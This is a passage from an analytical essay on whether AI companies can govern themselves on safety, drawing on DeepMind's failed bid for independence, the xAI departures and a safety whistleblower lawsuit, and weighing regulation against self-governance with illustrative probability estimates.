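DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, is a closer parallel to OpenAI. 9to5Google, citing a report in the magazine 1843, described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies reportedly signed the year before the sale. It was meant to stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. An ethics board would have sole control of any AGI DeepMind created, but outsiders did not know who sat on it.

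DeepMind's leaders later sought more independence. Their proposals included a partial separation from Google and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, as it hurried to respond to ChatGPT.

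If these reports are accurate, Google refused to grant the kind of independence that OpenAI's board had on paper. That supports the incentive argument, since a company that expects a technology to be extremely valuable has good reason to keep control of it. But DeepMind never got the structure it wanted, so we can't tell whether that structure would have withstood pressure. Google may also have had ordinary managerial reasons to run its AI research as one organisation.

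The episode also complicates the point about selection, because failures of self-governance can go unnoticed as easily as successes. It ended without a public crisis, and outsiders know about it mainly because people talked to reporters.

### Stability AI and xAI

Emad Mostaque's resignation from Stability AI adds the least evidence about self-governance. The company was short of money when investors pressed him to leave, so the dispute was largely about how to run a business. At OpenAI, by contrast, the directors could not keep out a chief executive they had fired. A critic could conclude from the two cases that investors decide who runs an AI company, as they often do in other industries.

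All 11 people who founded xAI with Elon Musk had reportedly left by late March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Musk wrote that month that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). SpaceX had bought xAI in February, and Fortune (2026) reported that Musk wanted the merger so that he could build data centres in orbit.

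We would need to know why each person left before treating so many exits as a judgment on the company's approach to safety. Greg Yang stepped down after being diagnosed with Lyme disease, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk's Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026). Others may have disliked the merger or the new plans.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising concerns about the risks of AI, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored this and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. He says Ba fired him abruptly in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately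 respond to a request for comment.

If Kim is right, his dismissal would be fairly strong evidence from a company with quite different ownership. It would also weaken the idea that a controlling owner can impose restraint, because the people directly below Musk would not have followed his instructions. For now, Kim's claim is one side's account in a lawsuit. He has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so he also has a professional interest in the subject.

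None of these episodes justifies the factor of three used in the illustrative calculation, but weak evidence from separate companies can add up. Suppose someone put the claim's probability at 60 percent after OpenAI's crisis and then treated Google's dismissals, DeepMind's failed bid and Kim's lawsuit as independent evidence. If each was 1.5 times as likely where self-governance generally fails as where it doesn't, the probability would rise to about 84 percent. Google owns DeepMind, so it might be safer to count those two episodes as one, which gives about 77 percent.

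Either figure could still be too high, because the calculation includes almost no successes. A fair survey would also count the times a safety team delayed a product or employees talked their managers out of a contract, but no list of these seems to exist.

### Would government do better?

Even if it were nearly certain that self-governance fails, that would not settle what should replace it. Mangu-Ward made this objection in 2024, when she doubted that politicians would manage AI better than the companies. The economist Harold Demsetz made the general point in 1969, when he criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach to policy, which compares a flawed real institution with an ideal one, and argued for comparing real institutions with each other.

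A real AI regulator might lack expertise, defer to the companies or come under political pressure. Boeing's 737 MAX shows that an agency can have full legal authority and still approve a dangerous product. Petersen wanted to call in "the long arm of the law" after Altman's dismissal, but the dismissal could not show that the law would work better than self-governance.

This is a good objection to replacing self-governance, but a weaker one to adding a second check. Suppose a company's tests miss 40 percent of dangerous flaws and a regulator's tests also miss 40 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 16 percent of the flaws will get past both. A regulator could therefore be worth having even if it were no better than the company at finding flaws.

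The benefit shrinks when the regulator depends on the company for information, because both will tend to miss the same flaws. The calculation also leaves out the expense of the second set of tests and any delay to useful products. Advocates are most convincing when they can name something that an outsider would catch and the company would miss. OpenAI's decision to continue testing after two security alerts in summer 2026 is a better example than anything in Altman's dismissal.

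### Attention to personalities

In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) objected to the debate's focus on individuals. She argued that technology executives benefit when the public talks about their opinions and moral character instead of about regulating their companies. The New Republic published the article in October, shortly after news broke that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers.

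People have spent a lot of time debating whether Altman is honest, but a good law on safety testing would look much the same either way. Some calls for oversight also focus too much on character. Jon Schweppe, policy director of the American Principles Project, told Fox News in November 2023 that the situation was like leaving the nuclear arsenal to "a few highly ideological tech bros". If a technology is that dangerous, it should worry us that a few private individuals control it, even if they are pragmatic and likeable. By emphasising their ideology, Schweppe made it sound as though better people might solve the problem.

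An executive's character matters when a safety check depends on their honesty, as Murati's testimony about Altman suggests. But a case for regulation that relies on one executive's faults becomes much weaker if he leaves or turns out to have been honest.

### A case that needs no scandal

The case for oversight can rest on incentives rather than on one company's failure. A developer that delays a model bears most of the loss, while much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people outside the company. An honest chief executive with a loyal board would face the same incentives. Economists reason about pollution in the same way, without relying on a scandal at any particular factory.

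Some people who wanted rules in November 2023, such as Schaake, already had reasons that did not depend on OpenAI's leadership crisis. Christopher Alexander of Pioneer Development Group told Fox News that policymakers had missed their chance during the early social media boom and should not repeat the mistake with AI. He thought the technology was not yet as dangerous as many feared but might become so.

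Before Altman's dismissal, someone convinced by the argument from incentives might have thought it 80 percent likely that self-governance generally fails. With the figures for a badly placed OpenAI, the crisis would have raised that estimate to about 86 percent. If it later turned out that the board had simply blundered, the estimate would only fall back to 80 percent.

The argument from incentives still needs evidence, because companies also have commercial reasons to be careful, including the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. American nuclear operators also had a strong shared interest in one another's safety. And we can't determine from incentives alone how dangerous AI is or how strict the rules should be.

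Leadership crises can help lawmakers design those rules, even when the crises are poor evidence about how often companies fail. Anyone drafting a law that relies on boards to enforce safety standards should consider how OpenAI's board lost, whether or not the same thing happens at another AI company.
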